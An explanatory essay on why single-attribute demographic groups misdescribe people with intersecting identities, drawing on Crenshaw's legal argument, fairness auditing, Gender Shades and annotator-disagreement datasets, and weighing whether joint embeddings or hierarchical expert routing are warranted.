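# Modelling people with intersecting demographic identities: why single-attribute groups fail and what joint embeddings and hierarchical routing could offer

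## What does it mean to model a person by demographic groups, and what does intersectionality add?

Demographic modelling uses a person's social groups to predict how they will judge a text, answer a question or react to a reply. Much of the work in machine learning concerns *annotators* (also called raters), the people who label or rate items for a dataset. Annotators who read the same online comment often score its toxicity differently, and these differences are partly related to age, gender, race or politics. An ordinary classifier returns one answer per comment, whereas a demographic model also takes a description of the reader and predicts that reader's answer.

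Developers want such predictions for several purposes, and each purpose has its own measure of success. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict individual ratings. They trained a model on five datasets covering offensive and toxic comments, the politeness of emails, harmful chatbot dialogue and doctors' conversations with patients. They scored it by the average distance between the predicted rating and each annotator's actual rating.

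A social scientist who simulates survey respondents cares more about the proportion of people who give each answer than about any single person. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this aim distributional pluralism and write it as $P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$. This means that the model *M*, when asked question *x* on behalf of group *g*, should give each answer *y* about as often as the humans *H* in that group do. One way to attempt this is persona prompting, which is telling a language model to answer as a person with stated attributes. A developer who wants a chatbot's replies to suit different users has a different aim, which Wu and Bodhwani call steerable pluralism. The model should faithfully follow whichever perspective or group it is given. They distinguish both aims from personalisation, because a system can predict one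 user's tastes very well and still misrepresent the disagreement in a population.

The choice of *g* matters because a model can be accurate for a whole population and wrong about every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures correctly predicts 50% support overall but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

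### What a majority label leaves out

Most training data for classifiers can't be used to compare groups, because the usual procedure collects a few labels per item and keeps only the most common one. Suppose that four of five annotators find a remark harmless and the fifth, the only one from the group it targets, finds it insulting. A majority vote labels this remark and others like it "harmless". Collecting ten times as many remarks would help random mistakes cancel out, but it wouldn't correct this error, because the people who would object are outnumbered every time.

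Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, measured how much disagreement majority voting discards in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. A standard classifier trained on the majority labels matched the majority in about 70% of its predictions on disputed posts. This proportion barely changed when the researchers tried to preserve the disagreement by training a model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. They note that this is probably because they averaged the 106 outputs at the end, which again favours the majority.

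Carelessness does not look like the main cause of the splits. HateXplain also records which words each annotator highlighted as the reason for a label. Among pairs who split between "hateful" and "offensive", 73.1% had highlighted substantially overlapping words, so they chose different labels based on much the same evidence. But the dataset has no demographic information, and we cannot tell from it whether the dissenters shared a demographic background.

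DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations, records who its raters are. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a small, interpretable model to individual annotators' safety labels in this dataset and found systematic differences between demographic groups in what they prioritised. They also point out that annotators may disagree because someone misunderstood the task, because the instructions were ambiguous or because they hold different values, and that a majority vote treats all of these alike. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers that touch on annotation and argue that the field mistakes pluralism for error and thereby silences minority perspectives.

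Some disagreement, however, is noise. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of disagreement modelling by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites work in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. It adds that demographic attributes explain little on less socially charged tasks, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings, and warns against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's views from a group average. Keeping the judgments separate also doesn't settle whose judgment should count, which *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) treats as a normative choice to be made for each task.

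### Crenshaw's argument

Predicting separately for women and men, or for Black and white readers, can still overlook people who are in the minority within each of their groups, because everyone belongs to several groups at once. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described this problem in American discrimination law decades before anyone built such models. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) introduced the term *intersectionality* and criticised the "single-axis framework", the habit of treating race and sex as separate categories of experience and analysis.

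Her leading case was a suit by five Black women against General Motors. The facts come from the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the company's St. Louis plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. It hired 6 Black women for production in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. By late 1973, 155 of its roughly 8,500 workers were Black women, in a metropolitan area where Black women made up nearly 22% of the population. When a recession came, the plant laid people off by seniority in January 1974, last hired first. It laid off everyone hired after 24 May 1968, including every Black woman in the plant except the janitor.

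The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule perpetuated past discrimination. In May 1976 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against them in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976). The judge held that they could sue over race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", because that would create a "super-remedy" that the drafters of the law had never intended. The sex claim failed partly because General Motors had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, although those women were white. The judge thought the race claim was viable but wanted to merge it with another race suit against the company. The plaintiffs objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. After a second judge refused the merger, the court dismissed the whole action.

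Crenshaw concluded from this that if courts test for sex discrimination by looking at white women and for race discrimination by looking at Black men, the law protects Black women only where their experience matches that of either group. She did not conclude that courts should always treat Black women as a separate class. In another case she discussed, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, the court refused to let a Black woman represent all female employees because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. The ruling also barred the plaintiff from using the company's overall figures on women, so she had to rely on statistics about its very few Black women. Dividing a dataset into small groups creates the same problem of having too little data on each group.

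To reconcile the two criticisms, Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a person can be hit from one direction or from several at once. She wrote that Black women sometimes experience discrimination much as white women do, sometimes much as Black men do, and often in both ways at once. Sometimes they experience it specifically as Black women, in a form that is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination".

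Her evidence was a close reading of three cases, and she noted that other courts, including the Fifth Circuit in 1980, had held that the Civil Rights Act does protect Black women. Even in *DeGraffenreid*, the appeals court did not fully accept the district judge's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court opinions, it upheld part of the outcome on other grounds and reversed the rest. The case proves that a test that considers one attribute at a time can miss a harm altogether, but a handful of rulings cannot establish how often that happens.

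### Three ways to study combinations

The sociologist Leslie McCall sorted the research that followed by its attitude to categories. McCall (2005), in *The Complexity of Intersectionality*, described three approaches:

- *Anticategorical* work rejects the categories. It treats "woman" or "Black" as simplifying fictions that help to produce the inequality they describe.
- *Intracategorical* work studies life within one neglected combination, often through narratives or case studies. McCall credits it with founding the field.
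- *Intercategorical* work adopts the existing categories provisionally and compares all the combinations with one another.

Demographic models belong to the intercategorical approach. They take the categories on a survey form as given and look for differences between the people in them. The resulting descriptions are coarse. Munir and colleagues object that annotation schemes often reduce identity to binary or very broad racial markers. The number of groups also grows quickly with each added attribute. In McCall's example, gender gives two groups, crossing it with three social classes gives six, and adding race with only two values gives twelve.

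McCall treated the claim that the combinations differ as a hypothesis to test, since a broad group sometimes describes its members well enough. In her study of American wages in 1989, the wage gap between men and women in Dallas was smaller than the national average for urban areas, but among college graduates it was larger. In Detroit the pattern was reversed. A single figure for "the gender gap" would have misdescribed graduates in both cities.

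### The arithmetic of a combined group

A small invented example fixes the terms. Four groups of equal size rate how toxic a comment is, from 1 to 5, with these average ratings:

| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| White raters | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| All raters | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

An *attribute* is one demographic variable, here gender or race. A *single-attribute group* is everyone who shares one value of one attribute, such as all women, whose average is 3.2. A *cell*, called a stratum in some statistical papers, is everyone who shares a combination of values, such as Black women. The table has four cells, and a real dataset with five or six attributes can have thousands.

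The *additive prediction* for a cell is the overall mean plus the separate effect of each attribute. Women rate the comment 0.2 above the overall mean of 3.0, and Black raters rate it 0.3 above, so the additive prediction for Black women is 3.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 3.5. The *interaction* is the cell's true average minus this prediction. Black women's true average is 3.7, so their interaction is 3.7 − 3.5 = 0.2. White men have a prediction of 2.5 and a true average of 2.7, so their interaction is also 0.2. White women and Black men each average 0.2 below their predictions, so their interaction is −0.2.

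People often confuse the error from leaving out an attribute with the error from leaving out the interaction between attributes. In this example, a model given only the rater's gender predicts 3.2 for a Black woman, which is off by 0.5. A model that uses both race and gender but only adds their effects is off by 0.2. Most of the improvement here therefore comes from using both attributes, even without an interaction between them. How much a more elaborate model could gain depends on whether real ratings follow this pattern.

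Some analysts measure effects from a reference cell instead of the overall mean. If the reference cell is white men, at 2.7, being a woman adds nothing and being Black adds 0.2. That predicts 2.9 for Black women and leaves an interaction of 0.8. The same data can therefore give different interactions, so an interaction means little without its baseline. The averages also assume equal group sizes. If white women outnumbered Black women nine to one, the average for all women would fall from 3.2 to 2.8, close to the white women's 2.7.

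All of this is much narrower than what Crenshaw claimed. Three of the four kinds of experience she listed could leave the interaction at zero, namely a harm shared with white women, a harm shared with Black men, and the two added together. Only the fourth must appear as a departure from the sum. She was also writing about what employers and courts do to people, which a table of ratings doesn't record. The philosophers Gasdaglis and Madva observe that scholars have taken intersectionality as a claim about oppression, about experience, about the limits of discrimination law and about statistical analysis. Cho, Crenshaw and McCall (2013) describe a related debate over whether its subject is fixed by identity or takes shape within institutions and structures. Finding no interaction in a set of toxicity ratings would not refute any of those broader claims, and the ratings alone could not explain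 a large interaction.

### The parts of a model, and the gap in one of them

A neural network can only process numbers, so it represents a text, a person or a group as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that it learns. Similar things usually end up with similar embeddings. A demographic model may use one embedding for the comment, one for the annotator and others for the annotator's attributes, and join them before it predicts a rating.

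A *mixture of experts* is a network made of several subnetworks, called experts, only some of which are active for any given input. The *router*, or gate, scores the experts for each input and picks which ones to use. If the router receives demographic embeddings along with the text, different experts can come to specialise in the judgments of different groups. DEM-MoE, a model Xu and colleagues presented in 2025, works this way.

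In the limitations section of their paper, Xu and colleagues wrote that their model's structure "does not explicitly represent intersectional identities". Some experts did come to specialise in particular groups, but the design does not represent Black women as a unit distinct from "Black" and "woman". The researchers worried that this might essentialise identity, that is, treat a social category as a fixed inner nature that its members share. They proposed two directions for later work. A *joint embedding* would give each combination of identities its own representation, instead of just adding together separate ones. *Hierarchical routing* would send an input first to a broad group of experts, chosen by demographic category, and then to an expert for the particular combination. Either design would let the model represent the 3.7 in the table separately, if enough Black women had rated comments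 for the model to learn it.

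## Why do models built on one attribute at a time go wrong?

A model that treats attributes one at a time can misjudge people with a particular combination of attributes for four reasons. The majority within a group may dominate its average. The model may lack an attribute that matters. Errors in opposite directions may cancel out before anyone notices them. Finally, the attributes may truly interact, so that no sum of their separate effects can reproduce the result. Only an interaction calls for a model that represents combinations of attributes. The other three problems can arise even when people's ratings are perfectly additive, so showing that single-attribute groups fail does not by itself support joint embeddings or hierarchical routing.

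### Averages that describe the majority

In the invented example, the average for all women falls to 2.8 once white women outnumber Black women nine to one. A model that predicts 2.8 for every woman is off by 0.1 for white women and by 0.9 for Black women. Its average error across all women is 0.18, so a developer who checks its accuracy only for women as a whole will see little wrong.

Those ratings include an interaction, but a single-attribute model can go wrong without one. Suppose the ratings were exactly additive, with Black women at 3.5, Black men at 3.1, white women at 2.9 and white men at 2.5. If Black and white women are equally numerous, a model that uses only gender predicts 3.2 for a Black woman, which is 0.3 too low because the model leaves out race. If nine in ten women are white, the prediction drops to 2.96 and the error grows to 0.54, with the extra 0.24 coming from the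 imbalance. Adding each rater's race and estimating the two effects together, as an ordinary regression does, removes both parts of the error.

### Errors that cancel out

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a failure that is harder to detect. Imagine a population split evenly by race and by gender, and a classifier that passes every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. Half of each race and half of each gender pass, so checking either attribute alone shows no disparity, even though no Black woman or white man passes. Kearns and colleagues call this *fairness gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

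In this example, race and gender interact about as strongly as they can in their effect on pass rates. The additive prediction for Black women is 50%, but their true rate is zero. This interaction is in the classifier's decisions, and there may be none in the people it judges. Suppose a model of the earlier additive ratings predicts 3.2 for Black women, 3.4 for Black men, 3.2 for white women and 2.2 for white men. It is 0.3 too low for Black women and white men and 0.3 too high for the other two cells. If the cells are of equal size, the errors average to zero for women, for men, for Black raters and for white raters. The model therefore passes every single-attribute check despite being wrong in all four cells, where adding the effects of race and gender would have given the right answer. A model can acquire errors like these from its other inputs. Kearns and colleagues allow for a classifier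 that uses data the auditor never sees, such as consumer records that a credit-scoring company has bought.

The obvious remedy, checking every subgroup, is difficult because there are so many. Kearns and colleagues proved that this kind of audit is computationally equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a simple rule that predicts labels somewhat better than chance, even if no simple rule fits them well. The two tasks match because a subgroup is defined by a rule, such as "Black and female", and if that rule predicts whom the classifier rejects, the auditor has found a violation. Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for rules that only join attributes with "and", so we shouldn't expect a fast method that is guaranteed to find every violation.

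The result is also hopeful, because common methods such as logistic regression often work well on learning problems that are hard in theory. Kearns and colleagues used this to train a classifier through a game between a Learner, which tries to predict accurately, and an Auditor, which repeatedly looks for the subgroup with the worst fairness violation. On a dataset about crime in American communities, the procedure roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups defined by weighted combinations of 18 attributes.

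Their measure gives little weight to small subgroups, as Gohar and Cheng (2023) point out in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, because it multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of people and falls 50 percentage points short scores 0.005. A group that makes up half the population and falls 2 points short scores 0.01, so the measure ranks it as the worse case. The weighting makes the audit feasible with limited data, but it understates large gaps in the small groups the audit would most need to protect.

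It is unclear how often single-attribute checks miss serious problems in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which common fairness methods frequently satisfied the checks on single attributes but still left substantial violations for combined groups. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) describes earlier experiments with more mixed results. The gaps for single attributes and for combined groups were unrelated, correlated or even equal, depending on the classifier and the dataset.

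### An effect that no sum can reproduce

When attributes truly interact, adding more of them one by one doesn't help. In the original example, the sum of the race and gender effects will be off by at least 0.2 in one of the four cells, whatever effects we choose and however much data we have.

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, devised a test that distinguishes this from the milder problems. They used California census data to predict three outcomes: income, public health coverage and whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They measured accuracy for Black women by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%.

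They first trained a small neural network on one cell at a time, always with the same number of people, and tested it on Black women:

| Outcome | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75% | 77% | 75% | 76% |
| Public coverage | 74% | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Travel time | 67% | 63% | 64% | 59% |

For income, it made no real difference whose data the network learned from. For the other two outcomes, data from Black women worked best. The researchers then trained the network on the best available mixture of data from white women and Black men, with none from Black women. This mixture did almost as well as data that included Black women for public coverage, but not for travel time. Most of what the network needed to predict public coverage could therefore be learned from people who shared one attribute with Black women. Only the travel-time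 result suggests something specific to the combination of attributes, and Wang and colleagues describe the results as somewhat noisy. A developer who saw only the table might have concluded that two of the three tasks needed a joint model.

### *Gender Shades*

The best-known evidence against single-attribute checks comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial services that guess whether a face is male or female. The study used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and by lighter or darker skin. The first seven rows below give the percentage of faces that each service got wrong in spring 2017. The last row is the additive prediction for darker-skinned women, calculated from the first three rows.

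| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| All women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| *Additive prediction for darker-skinned women* | *17.3* | *27.8* | *30.6* |

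Gender alone gives an estimate of 10.7% for Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women, about half the true figure of 20.8%. Adding the effect of skin type raises the estimate to 17.3%. Across the three services, adding skin type closes between about half and almost three quarters of the gap between the gender-only estimate and the true rate. The rest is interaction, although its size depends heavily on the baseline. Measured from lighter-skinned men instead of from the overall mean, the additive prediction for Microsoft is only 7.7%, so the interaction is 13.1 points instead of 3.5. Some interaction is also unavoidable on this scale, because the additive prediction for lighter-skinned men at Microsoft is an impossible error rate of −3%.

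To check whether poorer photographs from some countries might explain the pattern, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis using only South African members of parliament, whose pictures were consistent in quality. Microsoft's service made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women in this group, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

These figures are out of date. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions. The gap between the best and worst cells had shrunk from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. IBM left the facial recognition market in 2020. Microsoft later announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would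 retire tools that are supposed to infer gender, age or emotion from a face, and it gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

### Does the harm grow with each added attribute?

In a more recent study, *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP*, Oketch, Lalor and Abbasi (2025) collected Swahili texts from 2,170 Kenyans about four health topics, including their anxiety about visiting a doctor. The participants also answered survey questions that scored the same attitudes. The researchers trained language models to predict from the text whether a person's score was high or low, then compared the predictions across groups defined by gender, age, tribe, education and income.

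Their main measure was *disparate impact*, the ratio between two groups' rates of positive predictions:

$$DI = \frac{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid \text{protected group})}{P(\hat{y}=1 \mid \text{privileged group})}$$

If a model predicts "high" for 30% of older women and 40% of younger men, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75, where 1 would mean equal rates. American employment guidelines use a threshold of 0.8, known as the "four-fifths rule". *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) extends this rule to every pair of intersectional groups.

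Oketch and colleagues report that disparities intensify as attributes combine. For mBERT, a multilingual language model, the ratio on the anxiety task fell from about 0.83 for single groups to below 0.72 for five-way combinations. But in their appendix, which covers four models on four tasks and goes up to three-way combinations, most disparities shrink. Between single groups and three-way combinations, the ratio moved closer to 1 in 11 of the 16 pairings of model and task, stayed the same in two, and moved away from 1 by just 0.01 in another two. The remaining pairing is mBERT on anxiety, where the ratio fell from 0.90 for single groups to 0.86 for two-way combinations and 0.83 for three-way combinations.

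Small groups could explain much of the five-way figure. The researchers excluded only groups with fewer than two members, and a group of older, poorer, less educated women from certain tribes may contain a few dozen people out of 2,170. Suppose it contained 25, and the model's true rate of positive predictions was 50% in every group. Chance alone would then produce a ratio of 0.72 or lower about one time in nine, so one such result among 16 pairings would not be surprising. Chance is a weaker explanation for the decline from one to three attributes because those groups are larger, but they overlap, so their results don't independently confirm one another.

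Random error always inflates measures of how much groups differ, even though it pushes an individual ratio up as often as down. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved this for several common measures in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. The measured variance between groups is, on average, the true variance plus the groups' average sampling variance. If every cell has 25 people and a true rate of 50%, the cells will appear to differ by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points even though their true rates are the same. On a widely used income dataset, Lum and colleagues found that apparently significant disparities stopped being significant after they corrected for this. A search for the worst-treated cell has the same bias, which increases as the cells become smaller and more numerous.

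Even a real decline in mBERT's ratio would not show that the attributes interact. If five unrelated attributes each had a ratio of 0.90 and the disadvantages multiplied, the five-way ratio would be 0.59, which is lower than the reported ratio of just below 0.72. Disparate impact also doesn't measure whether the predictions are right. If older women with low incomes really were less anxious about doctors, an accurate model would have a ratio below 1. But mBERT's predictions of anxiety were barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 54%. I would therefore treat the Swahili results as a reason to test combinations of attributes on larger samples, not as a measurement of how quickly harm accumulates.

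### When coarse groups are good enough

Checks on single attributes do sometimes limit how badly a cell can fare. Molina and Loiseau measure the gap between two groups as the logarithm of the ratio between their prediction rates, ignoring its sign. They proved that the largest gap between any two cells, $u^*$, is then at most the sum of the largest gaps $u_k^*$ for each attribute:

$$u^* \le \sum_k u_k^*$$

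Because these are logarithms, adding gaps means multiplying ratios. If women pass at 0.9 times the rate of men, and Black people at 0.9 times the rate of white people, the lowest pass rate of any cell must be at least 0.81 times the highest.

The guarantee holds under two conditions. The attributes must be independent of one another in the population as a whole, and also among people who receive the same prediction. The gerrymandered classifier meets only the first condition. Race and gender are independent in that population as a whole, but among those who pass, every Black person is a man. Molina and Loiseau acknowledge that real data almost never meet both conditions exactly.

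They therefore tested the sum as an approximation on 1990 US census data covering almost 2.5 million people, using eight attributes at a time. It came reasonably close to the true worst gap, and with samples of 100 to 2,000 people it was much more reliable than estimating each cell directly. Combining some attributes where the data allowed improved it further. But the approximation failed on artificial data in which they drew each cell's rate at random. With ten attributes, the differences between cells averaged out, so the single-attribute gaps were close to zero however badly individual cells fared. Coarse checks are therefore useful to the extent that real populations are more like the census data than the random data.

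There is also a case for using coarse groups in training. Wang and colleagues gave six algorithms data on the same people, with those in the census category "Asian Pacific Islander" labelled in three ways: as one group, as two (Asian and Pacific Islander) or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. They always evaluated the results on the finest groups, measuring the largest difference between groups in the true positive rate, the proportion of people with an outcome for whom the model correctly predicts it.

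The finest labels often didn't give the best results, even though the test used those same labels. The smallest difference on the travel-time task, 0.03, came from the method of Kearns and colleagues when it received only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from sharing data. Each group in this experiment had at least 300 members, so groups of only a few people don't explain the result.

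The researchers found no rule for predicting which level of detail would work best, and recommend combining knowledge of the groups with experiments. For evaluation, they say developers should generally test a model on the finest groups they can identify, with error bars for the small ones, even if they trained it on coarser ones.

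## How much do combined groups differ beyond the sum of their parts?

If a model already adds up the effects of race, gender and age, representing their combinations can help only where real groups differ from that sum. In American opinion surveys, these differences are small on average. Studies of people who rate chatbots and images report larger differences, but mostly from small groups or with measures that could rise even if the effects were purely additive. When language models judge a described person, they treat a few combinations of labels in ways that adding the labels' separate effects can't explain.

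### Survey answers nearly add up

In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) mainly tested whether language models can stand in for survey respondents. To judge the models, they first measured how attributes combine in real people. They used 15 waves of the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel from 2017 to 2021, with 2,524 to 10,221 respondents per wave. They described each respondent by age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education.

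For every question, the researchers calculated how far each group's answers shift from those of the whole population. One question asked how much people worry about paying their bills. In the population, 34% answered "a lot", 40% "a little" and 26% "not at all". Among people earning $100,000 or more, the figures were 12%, 43% and 45%. The shift for high earners is about −22, +3 and +19 percentage points, so about 22% of them would have to change their answer to match the population.

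If attributes simply add, the shift for Black Republicans should equal the shift for Black people plus the shift for Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked for the weights α and β that best reproduce the real shift of each pair:

$$s_{AB} \approx \alpha\, s_A + \beta\, s_B$$

Weights of 1 and 1 mean plain addition, while weights of 1 and 0 mean that the second attribute adds no information once we know the first. Across all pairs with at least 100 respondents, the median weights were both 0.95.

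For each pair and question, the researchers also tested whether the sum of the two single shifts or the better of the two alone was closer in direction to the pair's real shift. The sum was closer in only 44.4% of 236,752 comparisons. This test favours the single shifts, because the researchers pick the better one after seeing the answer, and sampling noise often makes one of them look good. Even in artificial populations that were exactly additive and had the same sample sizes, the sum was closer only 49.3% of the time. With at least 200 respondents per pair, the sum was closer 47.8% of the time for real people, against a ceiling of 52.5% in the additive populations.

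The pairs' shifts were also no longer than addition predicts, and if anything slightly shorter, possibly because attributes overlap. Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, so their shift already includes part of the Democrats' shift, and adding the two counts that part twice. A regression that estimates both effects together would avoid this double counting.

A further check shows that a joint model could gain little on a typical pair. The researchers estimated the shift for each single attribute from a random half of the respondents, then compared the sum of those shifts with the pair's answers in the other half. On average, 10.6% of people in the pair would have had to change their answers to match the sum. Two random halves of the same pair differed by 13.4% because of sampling noise. This implies that even a perfect prediction would have missed by about 9.5% (13.4 divided by √2), so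 the sum was about one percentage point worse than a perfect prediction.

### More distinctive without any interaction

Yet groups defined by more attributes do differ more from the population. After correcting for sampling noise, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that the average squared distance between a group's answers and the population's rose from 0.0082 for groups defined by one attribute to 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three, which is 2.5 times the figure for one.

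Addition alone would produce roughly this increase. If each attribute shifts a group's answers by the same distance but in unrelated directions, the squared distances add up, as they do for the sides of a right-angled triangle. Two attributes then double the squared distance and three triple it. The observed increase is a little smaller. In ordinary distance, groups with three attributes are about 1.6 times as far from the population as groups with one, whereas addition would give about 1.7.

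A model given only one attribute therefore misses a lot, but a model that adds the effects of three should recover most of it. The result supports collecting more attributes per person much more than it supports learning a separate representation for each combination.

The main gap in this evidence is that it leaves out the rarest groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos mention that a single wave of a survey like this contains roughly thirty Black Republicans, far below the 100 respondents the additivity test required. Medians over hundreds of thousands of comparisons could also hide a few combinations that interact strongly. The survey covers only one country, in English, with fixed answer options.

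### A large share of a small difference

At first sight, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found the opposite. Their project, HUMAINE, asked 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to chat with two anonymous language models side by side, then pick the better one or declare a tie. Their ranking of the models assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add. To check that assumption, they compared how often different groups declared ties:

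| Country | Attributes | Share of variance from interactions | Average interaction (points) | Largest interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Age × politics | 7% | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| US | Age × ethnicity | 41% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| US | Politics × ethnicity | 41% | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| UK | Age × politics | 35% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| UK | Age × ethnicity | 29% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| UK | Politics × ethnicity | 50% | 2.4 | 8.5 |

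Interactions can explain 41% of the variance in the US without ever exceeding 2 percentage points, because the groups differ so little overall. Suppose younger people declare ties 10% of the time and older people 12%, and an interaction with ethnicity moves each combined group up or down by 0.8 points. The four groups then have tie rates of 9.2%, 10.8%, 11.2% and 12.8%, and the interaction accounts for 39% of the variance between them. If the two age groups were 20 points apart instead of 2, the same interaction would account for less than 1%. The percentage measures the interaction's share of the differences between groups, but a developer needs the figure in points, which shows how wrong an additive model would be.

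Even the small US figures may be mostly noise. At a tie rate of about 11%, the standard error is 2.4 points for a group of 170 observations and 1.4 points for a group of 500, which is near the typical size. Even if the true tie rates were purely additive, sampling error would produce apparent interactions about as large as those in the table. Petrova and colleagues consider their US estimates stable because every group has at least 170 observations, and they report no correction for sampling error. The UK figures are even less certain. The group of Black Reform UK supporters has 26 observations and a standard error of about 6 points. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that such small groups may have enlarged the UK interactions.

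Tie rates also measure how decisive people are, and two groups could declare ties equally often while preferring different models. The study reports effects on model preferences only for each attribute separately. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

### Raters of chatbot and image safety

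Safety ratings are closer to what demographic models usually have to predict. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early analysis, draws on ratings from 252 people in the US and India. They judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters.

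Across all the conversations, however, most racial groups did not clearly differ once the researchers held the other attributes constant. Differences appeared when they combined race with gender. White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men of the same group, while East Asian women reported fewer, so no single gender effect fits all three groups. The researchers estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe.

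Education made little difference in most groups. The study's most striking result was for Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education, whose odds of reporting unsafe content were an estimated 3.12 times those of white raters. But the study had only 10 Indigenous raters, a category that included American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and others. The 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are consistent with anything from odds a fifth lower to odds almost sixteen times as high. The estimate is a reason to recruit more Indigenous raters, but it is too uncertain to use for predicting their judgments.

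Homan and colleagues also compared models with and without interactions, and found that they had roughly the same predictive power. In the models fitted to all the data, interactions raised the share of variance explained by the raters' attributes and the phase of data collection from 28.1% to 29.7%. This is weaker evidence for additivity than it appears, because both models also gave each rater a personal baseline (a feature of the multilevel method they used). If East Asian women tend to find conversations safe, their personal baselines can absorb that tendency even in the model without interactions. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how well either model would predict the ratings of a new rater, who has no baseline yet.

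The newer DIVE dataset has larger and more evenly sized groups. To build it, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025) recruited 637 people to judge how harmful 1,000 AI-generated images were, given the prompts that produced them. The raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, three age groups and five ethnic groups. The researchers scored each group by dividing the agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. A score above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders.

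Black Gen Z raters (aged 18 to 27) had a cohesion score of 1.39, compared with 1.12 for Black raters and 1.04 for Gen Z raters. A score above 1 means that a group's members agreed more with one another than with outsiders, and a score below 1 means the reverse. Black millennials had the next highest score, 1.30. Of the 31 two-attribute groups, only these two had scores that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Narrower groups weren't always more cohesive. East Asian Gen Z raters scored 1.00, and Latinx raters aged 44 and over scored 0.83.

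Additive effects alone could explain why the 1.39 is well above both 1.12 and 1.04. Being Black and being young might each change which images a person finds harmful, with the two changes adding together. Two young Black raters would then share both changes, whereas two Black raters of different ages would share only one, so the smaller group would agree more without any interaction. The score is also a ratio of small numbers, since overall agreement in DIVE was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement of 0.28 within a group and 0.20 with outsiders would be enough for a score of 1.4. DIVE therefore gives good evidence that young Black raters share a distinctive view of harm, but these scores don't show whether an additive model would miss it.

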